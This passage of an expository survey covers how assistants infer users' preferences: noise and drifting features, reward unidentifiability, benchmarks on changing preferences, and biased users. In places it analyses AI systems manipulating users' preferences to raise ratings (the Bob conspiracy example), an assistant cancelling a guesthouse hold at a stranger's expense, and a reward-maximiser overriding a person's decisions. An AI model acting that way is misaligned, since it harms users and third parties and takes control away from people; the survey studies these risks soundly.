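|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps, no mistakes | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps that choose correctly 73% of the time | 50% | 39% | 0% |
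| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated answers reveal the camps, but people must also be able to abstain if random choices are to be distinguished from a lack of preference. The paper suggests averaging out noise, personalising replies for lasting camps, and asking further questions when many people have no preference. For the camps that are right 73% of the time, τ is 0.21. If μ is already well known, about 370 people who answer twice are enough to estimate τ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The paper's guarantee for all populations requires about 3,500 such pairs and 14,000 single answers.

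The paper's validation uses only synthetic data, generated from the same model its theorems assume. In those tests, only repeats and abstentions together reliably led to the correct choice among the three responses. The results confirm the mathematics but don't show that real people's answers fit the model.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two answers are independent once we know the person's type. Suppose there are no lasting camps, but everybody is rushed in half their sessions and relaxed in the rest. Rushed people pick the verdict 73% of the time and relaxed people 27%. Two answers from the same session then disagree 39% of the time, just as they would if there were two camps, while answers from different sessions disagree 50% of the time, as we would expect without camps. A provider looking for lasting preferences should therefore repeat its question in another session,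 preferably after the user has forgotten the first answer.

The same difficulty arises when economists study choices over time. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) warns that correlated errors, effects of past choices and changing types can all look like stable differences between people. It also describes a partial check. If each person has a fixed type and independent noise, then in a constant situation every order of the same choices is equally likely. For example, three verdicts followed by three lists should be as common as any other order of three verdicts and three lists. If long runs are more common than this predicts, something else is affecting the choices, but the check doesn't show what.

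### Features that drift

Some features change too slowly to count as states and too much to count as traits. The *local-level model*, which *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates* (2024) sets out, describes them with two equations:

feature in the next session = feature in this session + random step

observation = feature in this session + noise

Let the noise have a variance of 1 and the random step, or drift, a variance of q. If both follow a normal distribution, the exact Bayesian update is the *Kalman filter*, which moves the estimate part of the way towards each new observation:

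new estimate = (1 − K) × old estimate + K × observation

If q is constant and above zero, K settles at a fixed value. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the equations for it, K = P/(P + 1) and P = K + q, where P is the error variance just before an observation. Because the noise variance is 1, K is also the error variance just after the observation. Combining the equations gives K² + qK − q = 0, so K is 0.095 when q is 0.01.

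For a fixed trait, the error variance after n observations is 1/n, which falls towards zero. For the drifting feature, it settles near 0.095, so even after years of conversation, the assistant can estimate the present value only about as precisely as it could estimate a fixed trait from 11 observations. When drift is slow, this limit is close to the square root of the drift variance q, so halving it requires a q one quarter as large. The consistency theorems for fixed types don't help, because the feature has no fixed value for the belief to converge to.

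The settled filter gives older observations less weight. Its memory lasts −1/ln(1 − K) observations, or about ten here, by the formula in *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026). The right forgetting rate depends on the feature, as the error variances below show.

| Estimate | Fixed trait | Feature with drift variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 100 sessions | 0.01 | 0.34 |
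| Average of the last 1,000 sessions | 0.001 | 3.33 |
| Kalman filter with K = 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Latest observation only | 1 | 1 |

If an assistant treats the drifting feature as a fixed trait, its estimate becomes less accurate as its history grows. After 1,000 sessions, it would do better to use the latest message alone, yet it would calculate its error variance as 0.001. Treating a fixed trait as drifting does less damage in this example, where the error falls to 0.05 and then levels off.

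An assistant that mistakes a passing state for a lasting trait might remember that a user wanted short replies during a deadline and, months later, answer their question about a diagnosis in two lines. If it treats a lasting trait as temporary, it might forget a lifelong dietary rule and suggest a meal the user can't eat, or keep asking whether the rule still applies.

To choose K, the assistant has to know how fast the feature drifts. The ordinary Kalman filter needs a known, constant drift variance, but *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* extends the filter to estimate it. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* explains that a surprising observation could come from drift or from noise. The assistant should learn faster from each message if there is more drift, but more slowly if there is more noise. Observations far apart in time help to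 separate the two. With no drift, the difference between any two observations has a variance of 2. With a drift variance of 0.01, it is 2.01 for neighbouring sessions but 3 for sessions 100 apart.

A conversion is a sudden change, so tracking it requires *change detection*. Suppose a user asks for something shorter after 80% of replies, then changes into the type that does so after 40%. If the assistant assumes that types never change, 100 messages before the change build up such strong odds in favor of the first type that it takes about 88 more, on average, to bring them back to even. If it instead allows a 1% chance of a change before each message, its odds before a message can't exceed 99 to 1, and it recovers in about a dozen messages or fewer. This also causes occasional false alarms, because the assistant now infers that the user has probably changed after four messages in a row without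 a request. A user who hasn't changed will produce such a run about once in 780 messages.

### Preferences that the assistant changes

The assistant's own replies can also change what a user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. The user's reward function depends on a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the state of the world:

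T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him produces a higher total in any interaction of three steps or more. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, however, the system will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often cannot act.

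They define influence by comparing how θ evolves under the system's policy with how it would have evolved if the system had done nothing. A history covers only the first case. Suppose an assistant always gives verdicts. One user wanted them all along, while another had no preference at first and came to want them after receiving several. If both thank the assistant politely from the start, their histories under this policy can't be used to distinguish them. Asking them now doesn't help, because both will truthfully say they want verdicts. They differ in what they would have wanted if the assistant had replied differently.

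An experiment can help determine whether a user's preference comes from the replies they have received. Suppose a provider randomly assigns new users to receive either verdicts or lists of considerations for a month. Afterwards, 80% of the verdict group and 40% of the list group want verdicts, so the type of reply made a difference of 40 percentage points. But for any one user in the verdict group who now wants verdicts, the probability that they would not have wanted them after a month of lists could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. The experiment can't narrow this range because each user receives only one type of reply during their first month.

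Researchers can also mistake a lasting preference for the influence of past choices. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) distinguishes true dynamics, where a past choice affects the next one, from spurious dynamics, which come from unobserved differences between people. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) reports that, in employment data on 5,097 Americans, ignoring lasting differences roughly doubles the apparent effect of past employment. Similarly, a long run of verdicts in a user's history may mean that verdicts make the user want more of them, or only that the user has always liked them.

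*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a network to predict how users' preferences would have developed under a different recommendation policy. According to the paper, this is hard partly because the network has to learn from behaviour under the policy users did experience. For real users, the predictions also can't be compared with actual preferences under the other policy, because the users never experienced it.

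Knowing exactly how θ changes would not settle which preferences the assistant should serve. Carroll and colleagues note that the story behind an example can change how we judge the influence even when the mathematics stays the same. The same equations might describe both a tutor who gives a reluctant pupil a love of algebra and the system that converts Bob.

### Tests of language models on changing preferences

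Some models hardly adapt even to a state that the prompt describes. Harry and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, all older models, 127 questions with either one of six descriptions of the user or no description. Adding a description changed the replies, but they differed little between descriptions, for example between a distressed user and a driven one. The test measured similarity of meaning, so it may have missed changes of tone. Many of the questions also came from an opinion survey, where the user's mood need not affect the answer. Reward models did react to the descriptions, but inconsistently. When the user was distressed, one scored the same replies higher and two scored them lower.

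Other benchmarks examine both timing errors. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) simulates 2,939 multi-session conversations in which a preference can be established, uncertain or revised. Its wrong reply options include some that rely on outdated preferences and some that ask too many questions. *DynamicMem* (2026) simulates 15 months of users' lives across 16 applications. None of the five memory systems it tests is good at both keeping facts that stay true and replacing facts that change, because the mechanism that protects lasting facts tends to block updates. In one case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a system that kept a running summary crossed out a user's old taste for spicy food and pork, and did better over 20 tasks than one that searched separate records. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, also reports that current models handle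 drifting preferences badly.

In real conversations, nobody knows exactly when a preference changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates 360 users, each with six months of conversations. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but doesn't restate her preference. Each of the benchmark's 4,245 questions offers five replies. If a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

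The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. On average, 29.2% of a model's wrong answers were the outdated reply, and every model was above the 25% expected if wrong answers were evenly spread. Every model was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points. Most of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than the change. One cause is that Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history.

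Their smaller test of 200 changed preferences isolates the problem better. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. With only the relevant conversations, they scored 27.0% and 58.0%, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Searching for passages similar to the question doesn't solve this either, because a conversation about a promotion may never mention how the user likes to discuss philosophy. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size.

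People can often guess how a life event is meant to change a simulated user's preference. Li and colleagues told three annotators the user's old preference and showed them the user's messages about the event. At least two of the three picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 items. Their task was easier than the models' because they chose between descriptions of preferences rather than between replies. Their agreement shows only that the changes are plausible, and real users may not change in the same way. For example, many real chief executives may still enjoy Socratic discussion.

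Such changes seem to be uncommon in Li and colleagues' data on real people. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before a planned new experience and again two weeks later. Two to five of the six ratings shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale in only 17.5% of 470 events, whereas 59% of the benchmark's questions concern preferences that have changed. An assistant that keeps its old estimate after learning of an ordinary life event will usually be right. Even the 17.5% may overestimate lasting change, because one rating before an event and one after can't distinguish a new trait from a passing mood.

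## Values that past choices leave undetermined

Even if a user's values never change and the user always picks the option that best serves those values, a complete record of their choices can leave some of the values undetermined. Someone who always takes the 6 a.m. train may like arriving early or may dislike the crowds on later trains, and the record fits both explanations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the reward functions that fit the evidence equally well the *feasible set*. They say most methods pick one member of this set arbitrarily and treat it as the true one.

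### Different rewards, same choices

We cannot infer the units of a person's rewards from their choices. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that multiplying all of a person's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to the reward of every situation, leaves the person's best behaviour unchanged in every environment. They call such reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* and compare them to counting in dollars or in cents. They also point out that any record of choices fits a person who cares about nothing, because that person has no reason to prefer any action.

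*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. It takes any function Φ that gives a number, the *potential*, to each situation s, and turns the reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a leads from s to s′, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward that comes one step later. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) for the situation it leads to, and the second step, discounted once, subtracts the same amount. If the potentials are bounded, all the added terms cancel over time except −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the person started and not on what they did.

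Anna and Ben are hypothetical writers with γ = 0.9. Each gets a reward of −6 for the effort of writing a draft. Anna's only other reward is 10 for finishing the book. Ben also gets 4.5 for completing a draft and 5 for finishing the book, and he loses 0.5 in every period that he leaves the draft untouched. His rewards are Anna's after shaping, with a potential of 5 for having a draft and 0 otherwise.

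| Plan | Total for Anna | Total for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 |
| Write the draft, then finish | −6 + 9 = 3 | −1.5 + 4.5 = 3 |
| Write the draft, wait one period, then finish | −6 + 8.1 = 2.1 | −1.5 − 0.45 + 4.05 = 2.1 |
| Write the draft, then abandon it | −6 | −1.5 − 4.5 = −6 |

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment. Without more knowledge of the environment, shaping and a change of units are the only changes to the rewards for steps that are certain to do this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misstatement that a loop earns no shaping reward. Every step around a loop can carry a bonus, but the discounted total of these bonuses is the same for every plan.

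Rewards in situations that the user could never have reached can take any value. If the user could have reached a situation but stayed away, its reward has an upper limit, because a high enough reward would have led them to choose it, but no lower limit. A record with no flights fits someone who is terrified of flying as well as someone who slightly prefers trains.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

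*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function leave each kind of evidence unchanged. It assumes unlimited data from a person whose behavior matches the model exactly. In the table, "errors" follow a logistic formula with a known β, and an "episode" is a complete sequence of events from its start.

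| Evidence | Changes that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Behaviour without errors | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour with errors | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while its average stays the same |
| Comparisons of episodes, with errors | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and any change in situations out of reach |
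| Comparisons of parts of episodes, with errors | Only changes to impossible events |
| Comparisons of parts of episodes, without errors | Scaling and changes to impossible events, and in some environments other changes that keep the order of the rewards |
| Choices between gambles over episodes | Scaling, and everything that comparisons of episodes with errors can't detect |

We could distinguish Anna from Ben by asking them to compare parts of episodes. Suppose each must choose between a chore worth −3 and writing a draft, ignoring everything that follows from the draft. Anna would choose the chore, because the draft alone is worth −6 to her, and Ben would choose the draft. But the question is strange, and few people could answer it reliably.

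The comparisons used to train assistants reveal only differences between rewards, so they can't show whether the user was happy with either reply. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the part of the reward that comparisons miss can differ from one prompt to the next.

### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity that doesn't alter the decision is harmless, so an assistant that helps Anna and Ben plan their writing doesn't need to know which of them enjoys having a draft. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are enough to work out the best behaviour in the environment they came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they show only the order in which someone ranks outcomes, while a decision under risk also depends on how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

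Ambiguity about a user's values can be harmless until circumstances change, then lead to a mistake. Suppose an airline's flights have always been late 20% of the time, and a user has always preferred them to a train worth 6. The user may value arriving on time at 10 and late at 5, or on time at 12 and late at −3. The flight is worth 9 on average either way, so the user's past choices fit both cases. If delays rise to 50%, the flight is worth 7.5 in the first case, which still beats the train, but only 4.5 in the second, where the user should switch.

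Suppose the probabilities of an action's results change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any average value we pick, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that value under the new probabilities. The proof assumes that rewards depend on how an action turns out, as they do when a flight might be delayed.

Giving an assistant new powers can have the same effect. Suppose it has watched a user book hundreds of trips that differed in price and travel time, none of which harmed anybody else. We can write the value of a booking in dollars as

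value = −price − v × hours − w × harm

where harm is the loss to other people, also in dollars. The choices reveal v, say $20 an hour. But harm was always zero, so every value of w fits them equally well. The user then authorises the assistant to deal with hotels by itself. It finds that it can save $100 by holding a room at a small guesthouse until a cheaper one comes up elsewhere, then cancelling at the last minute, which costs the owner $150. The cancellation is worth 100 − 150w to the user, which is positive only if w is below two-thirds. If the developer fitted a model to price and time alone, w is zero by default, and the assistant cancels. (Whether it should do this to the owner even for a user who doesn't mind is a moral question that the user's preferences don't settle.)

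Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, cancelling risks a loss of $50 and not cancelling risks a loss of $100, so cancelling is the better choice under this rule. If w can be as high as 2, cancelling risks a loss of $200, so leaving the booking alone is better. The user's record doesn't show which range is right. Molinari recommends starting from what the data alone determine, then reporting how each added assumption changes the answer. Here, the decision depends on the assumption that w is at most 1, meaning that the user cares no more about a stranger's dollar than about their own.

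The weight can stay hidden even when harm varies, if the harm always varies with price. Suppose every dollar the user saved cost somebody else a dollar. The choices then reveal only v / (1 − w). A user who pays up to $40 more to save an hour may value the hour at $40 and ignore the harm, or value it at $20 and give other people's losses half the weight of their own. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar problem with comparing replies. Complete replies are rarely short, so the comparisons provide little evidence about how much a user values completeness and brevity separately.

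### What would narrow the set

Amin and Singh separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the choice of units, from ambiguity that remains because the observer has seen too few environments. An experimenter who can design environments freely can remove the second kind. The experimenter first finds the situation the person values most by offering choices between pairs, with each round halving the number of candidates, and finds the worst in the same way. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the person is close to indifferent. For 1,000 situations and a precision of 1% of the range, this takes about 27 environments, but in each one the experimenter must see what the person would do in every situation.

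Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can choose only from a limited set of environments. They simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the observer could only place the walls and the most valuable square was worth 10. Even with the best single-maze method, the estimate of at least one square's reward was off by more than 5. They report that choosing further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible is effective.

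An assistant doesn't choose its user's circumstances. If none of the user's trips could harm anyone, the assistant can't learn w from them, however many it observes. Arranging a harmful trip as a test would cause that harm.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study people who choose with errors of a known form. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to one, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n undetermined. These n numbers correspond to the overall value of being in each situation, because behaviour in one environment doesn't separate an action's immediate reward from the later rewards it makes possible.

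Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with the same rewards are enough to determine those rewards up to a constant if the discount factors or transition probabilities differ sufficiently. For example, a different discount factor can distinguish Anna from Ben. If both become so impatient that γ falls to 0.5, writing and finishing the book is worth −6 + 5 = −1 to Anna and −1.5 + 2.5 = 1 to Ben, so she gives up and he carries on. This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which requires the bonus to match the discount factor. Different transition probabilities help because Cao and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the situation and the action, which rules out a bonus that depends on the result.

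Two environments can still be too alike to determine the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens if one shaping in the first environment and another in the second produce identical rewards. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are close to meeting this condition, small errors in the estimated behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. An assistant also has to wait for a suitable change in the user's environment, and that change must leave the user's values the same. A new job, for example, may change both what a user can do and what they want.

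Instead of waiting, the assistant could describe the guesthouse booking as a hypothetical and ask whether the user would want it to cancel. The answer would show whether w is below two-thirds (yes) or above it (no), which is all this decision requires. If the assistant thinks w is equally likely to be 0 or 1, cancelling without asking is worth $25 to the user on average, and asking first raises this to $50 if the user answers truthfully. If later decisions require a more precise figure and w lies between 0 and 2, five well-chosen questions would narrow it to a range of about 0.06.

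This works only if users answer as they would really choose, and if somebody has thought to ask about harm to others. An assistant that represents trips only by price and time has no reason to ask about it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar favour making targeted changes to replies when developers collect comparisons. This helps with features the developers have thought of, but there will usually be others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone can realistically eliminate the ambiguity, except possibly in very narrow domains.

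### Strength of preference, within and between people

Choices involving gambles can reveal how strong a user's preference is, which error-free choices between guaranteed outcomes can't. Suppose a user is indifferent between a direct flight and a gamble with a 70% chance of the same flight in first class and a 30% chance of a journey with two stops. On a scale of how much the user values the three outcomes, the direct flight is then 70% of the way from the worst to the best.

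We can infer the strength of a preference from error rates only if we know β. Someone who picks the verdict over the considerations 73% of the time may have a utility gap of 1 and a β of 1, or a gap of 0.5 and a β of 2, since the formula contains only their product. The same problem arises when we compare people. Another user who picks their preferred reply 95% of the time may care roughly three times as much as the first user, or may be roughly three times as careful.

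Gambles don't solve this, because a person's choices between them only show where an outcome falls between that person's own best and worst. Amin and Singh set the worst to 0 and the best to 1 for convenience in writing down one agent's rewards. Applying the same convention to everyone would assume that all users have the same amount at stake.

An assistant that serves one user can ignore the problem, because scaling doesn't change which reply is best for that user, but a provider that wants one policy with the highest average utility can't. In the job-offer case with one user in four wanting a verdict, sending everyone the considerations gave the highest average, 0.75. If replies matter ten times as much to the users who want verdicts, sending everyone a verdict is best, with an average of 2.5. Users who choose without error would make the same choices in both cases. Asking people what they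 would pay for each reply provides a common unit, but a dollar usually means less to a rich user than to a poor one.

### Filling the gaps from other people

One reply is that the assistant can learn from other users. If 80% of them have agreed to cancellations like the one at the guesthouse, it can start with an 80% probability that this user would agree too. That is better than leaving w at zero by default, and a good prior may be all the assistant needs when little is at stake.

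But the user's own bookings are equally probable whatever w is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and they never change the odds. They can help only indirectly, for example if people who value their time highly also tend to care more about harm to others. Without such a link, an assistant that follows the majority will decide wrongly for the one user in five who objects, however long that user has used it.

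The other users also have to be comparable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers, so their choices are a poor guide to what a layperson with the same question wants. Similarly, people who have already given an assistant wide authority may care less about what it does to guesthouse owners than people who have withheld it do. When a power is completely new, no other user has faced the choice. Pooling more people's choices also can't put their preferences on a common scale, because each person's units are arbitrary.

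## Telling what users value from what they believe

Suppose Carla and Dev each insure a parcel, and each would pay at most $20 for the insurance. Carla thinks one parcel in five goes missing, and hers would cost $100 to replace. Dev knows the true figure is one in fifty, but his parcel holds family letters that he values at $1,000. The most each will pay is the probability of loss, as they see it, times the value of the contents, which comes to $20 for both. An assistant that sees only the purchases can't tell Carla from Dev, yet they need different help. The assistant should tell Carla the true rate, at which the insurance is worth $2 to her, while Dev should buy it.

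Carla's error is systematic, like the habit of always picking the shorter reply. A model that treats errors as random would therefore only assign a higher probability to her valuing her parcels at $1,000 after further purchases.

### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about people who don't choose well. They explain a person's behaviour by two hidden things: a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which is the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all the person's skill, biases and mistaken beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π describes what the person would do in every situation. The argument has four premises:

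1. The observer knows π, but has no other information about p or R.
2. For every possible reward function, some planner turns it into π.
3. The simplest pairs that fit π include some that nobody would accept as a description of a person.
4. Any pair that we would accept is more complicated than these.

It follows that neither the person's behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations picks out the person's values.

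Premise 2 holds because, for any reward function R, p can be the planner that ignores R and always produces π. As a result, whatever an assistant then does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Observing the person in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains when people choose perfectly, but it doesn't help here, because premise 1 already assumes the observer knows what the person does in every situation.

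For premise 3, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd pairs, which the table applies to Carla.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She cares about nothing and buys insurance anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to buy insurance for its own sake and never makes a mistake |
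| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates buying insurance and always does what she likes least |

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program for any pair that fits, including the sensible one, contains enough information to compute π. A few more lines turn π into each of the absurd pairs, so their shortest descriptions can't be much longer than that of the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves the length about the same. Someone who pursues R well behaves the same as someone who pursues the opposite of R equally badly, so behavior and simplicity don't distinguish the two.

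Premise 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that an accurate account of human error needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about which choices are rational, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine the answer.

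The conclusion depends on this conjecture more than it may seem. The proofs ignore differences of a few lines of code, but if the sensible pair were the shortest by that much, a prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit would heavily favour it. Which pair is shortest also depends on the programming language. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss this way, since a program that picks the worst option is about as short as one that picks the best.

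### Assumptions that would settle it

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have derived from observation alone. Developers can build such assumptions into an assistant. "People seldom do what they like least" rules out the third pair in the table, and "people rarely want insurance for its own sake" rules out the second. Few users would object to either assumption. But the true accounts of Carla and Dev are both sensible, so general assumptions like these don't show which account fits a given purchase.

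Researchers have made progress by assuming they know which biases to look for. Evans and colleagues, for example, infer people's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning. If an assistant knew that Carla overestimates the risk of loss tenfold, it could work back from her $20 to the correct value of $100. But if it applied the same correction to Dev, it would wrongly value his letters at $100 too. The assistant therefore has to know how strong the bias is in each user, and it can correct only for biases that its developers thought of.

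Another possibility is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand and stays in against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want to win his money and believe, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has an even better hand. These aims are opposites, but they lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her code uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. To do this with a person, we would need to know what the processes in their brain represent.

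Using what people say is much easier. If Carla writes "parcels are always going missing", she reveals a belief that an assistant could never isolate from her purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people's accounts of themselves are unstable too. The order of questions can change what people say they value, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other. An assistant that relies on speech also makes the normative assumption that people mostly mean what they say. This is much weaker than assuming that people choose perfectly, and ordinary conversation already depends on it.

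Mistakes about the planner can also lead an assistant to take too much control. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that maximises a person's inferred reward can increase that reward by overriding the person's decisions whenever they are not perfectly rational. An assistant that wrongly inferred that Dev overestimates risks would have a reason to cancel his insurance.

### Users who misread their own experience

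Carla may have reached her figure of one in five honestly, by remembering every lost parcel and forgetting many that arrived. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who learn sensibly from results they misread. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed probability of success, and after each result updates a belief about that option by Bayes' rule. The user chooses by *Thompson sampling*, drawing one plausible success rate for each option from the current belief and picking the option with the highest. The observer sees the picks but not the results.

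In the simplest case, the distortion is fixed. The user registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

With u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, options that work 60% and 30% of the time seem to work 52% and 31% of the time. Suppose a second, undistorted user has options that actually work 52% and 31% of the time. If both users start with the same beliefs, their first picks follow the same distribution. Whichever option they pick, both register a success with the same probability, so their updated beliefs and picks also follow the same distribution in every later round. The total variation distance between their records of picks is therefore zero, and any method that uses only the picks must be wrong at least half the time about one of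 them.

The harm depends on which of u and v is larger. If u is larger, the better option still seems better, and an assistant that adopts the user's favourite will choose well between the two. But it can choose badly when a new option appears. An option known to work 55% of the time looks better than one that seems to work 52% of the time, even if the user's current option really works 60% of the time. If v is larger, the worse option seems better. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the 60% option seems to work 50% of the time and the 30% option 65%. The user comes to favour the 30% option and looks exactly like someone for whom it is better.

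Biechy and colleagues checked the theorem by simulation. Two standard classifiers and an estimate of the best possible rule all had an accuracy of 0.500, the same as a coin toss, on records of up to 800 picks. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored between 0.488 and 0.507 on records of up to 400 picks.

An observer that also saw the real results could distinguish the two users. Biechy and colleagues exclude these results because a deployed assistant seldom sees them. They also exclude the user's own reports, since an assistant that relies on them might reinforce the bias it is meant to detect. Real assistants are less restricted, because users often describe how things turned out, and a delivery company may publish its loss rate. Records from many users in the same environment might also reveal the true rates, though Biechy and colleagues warn that this fails if users' environments can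 differ without limit.

### Testing for confirmation bias

A distortion can also depend on what the user already believes. In the model of *confirmation bias* that Biechy and colleagues use, the user registers every success correctly, but the more they expect an option to work, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Such a user can permanently settle on a poor option. In 1,824 of 4,000 simulated runs, the user settled on one that worked only half the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had 17 times the regret of unbiased ones.

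An observer can expose this bias by making the option fail. Unbiased users notice the failures and switch, while confident biased users see most of them as successes and keep choosing the option. The observer needed 16 rounds to identify the type of user with 95% accuracy when it also dictated the picks, and 27 when it could cause a failure only after the user had freely chosen the option. Both figures are far below the 260 rounds that the theorem guarantees are enough with dictated picks. Qwen3-4B did worse with the same kind of evidence. Even with records of 256 rounds, it correctly classified only 68% of users with dictated picks and 55% with free ones.

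This test can fail for a fixed distortion. If v = 0, the distorted user registers every forced failure as a failure, just as the undistorted user does, so the two users' records still follow the same distribution. If v is above zero, the distorted user sees some forced failures as successes and the distributions no longer match exactly, but Biechy and colleagues don't establish which interventions would identify the user.

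| Distortion | Watching the picks | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Can't reveal it | Can't reveal it if v = 0, open question if v > 0 |
| Confirmation bias | Open question | Reveals it if the user is confident enough in the option |

All of these users were simulated. Real people also act out of habit, caution or changing goals, and their biases may vary from day to day. Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using the test on the public. They expect 16 failures in a row to frustrate users or drive them away, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They favour low-stakes tests that people have consented to, with counter-evidence that people can verify.

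An assistant could meet these conditions by showing Carla the delivery company's loss rate and asking whether she still wants the insurance. If she drops it, her belief was probably the reason she bought it. If she keeps it, she may value peace of mind, or she may not trust the figure. A user with strong confirmation bias is especially likely to dismiss the figure, so the assistant would have to ask Carla why she kept the insurance.

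### Users who try to steer the system

Users who know that a system learns from their behaviour may choose their actions to teach it. The pedagogic builder who signalled a shape to a robot did this, but the robot's goal was to build whatever the builder wanted. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, examines what it takes to steer a system that instead maximises the time people spend with it.

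In one example, a user wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. They decide deliberately whether to listen, but impulse determines how long. They listen longer when the app plays the singer, so the app has a reason to keep playing those songs. The user can teach it not to by refusing the songs, but has to go without music in the meantime.

Let r(a) be the reward from the tempting item, r(b) the higher reward from the better one, and γ the user's discount factor. Someone who gives in receives r(a) at every step. Someone who refuses receives nothing now and r(b) at every later step. Refusing is worthwhile if

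γ × r(b) / (1 − γ) > r(a) / (1 − γ)

which we can rearrange as

1 / (1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

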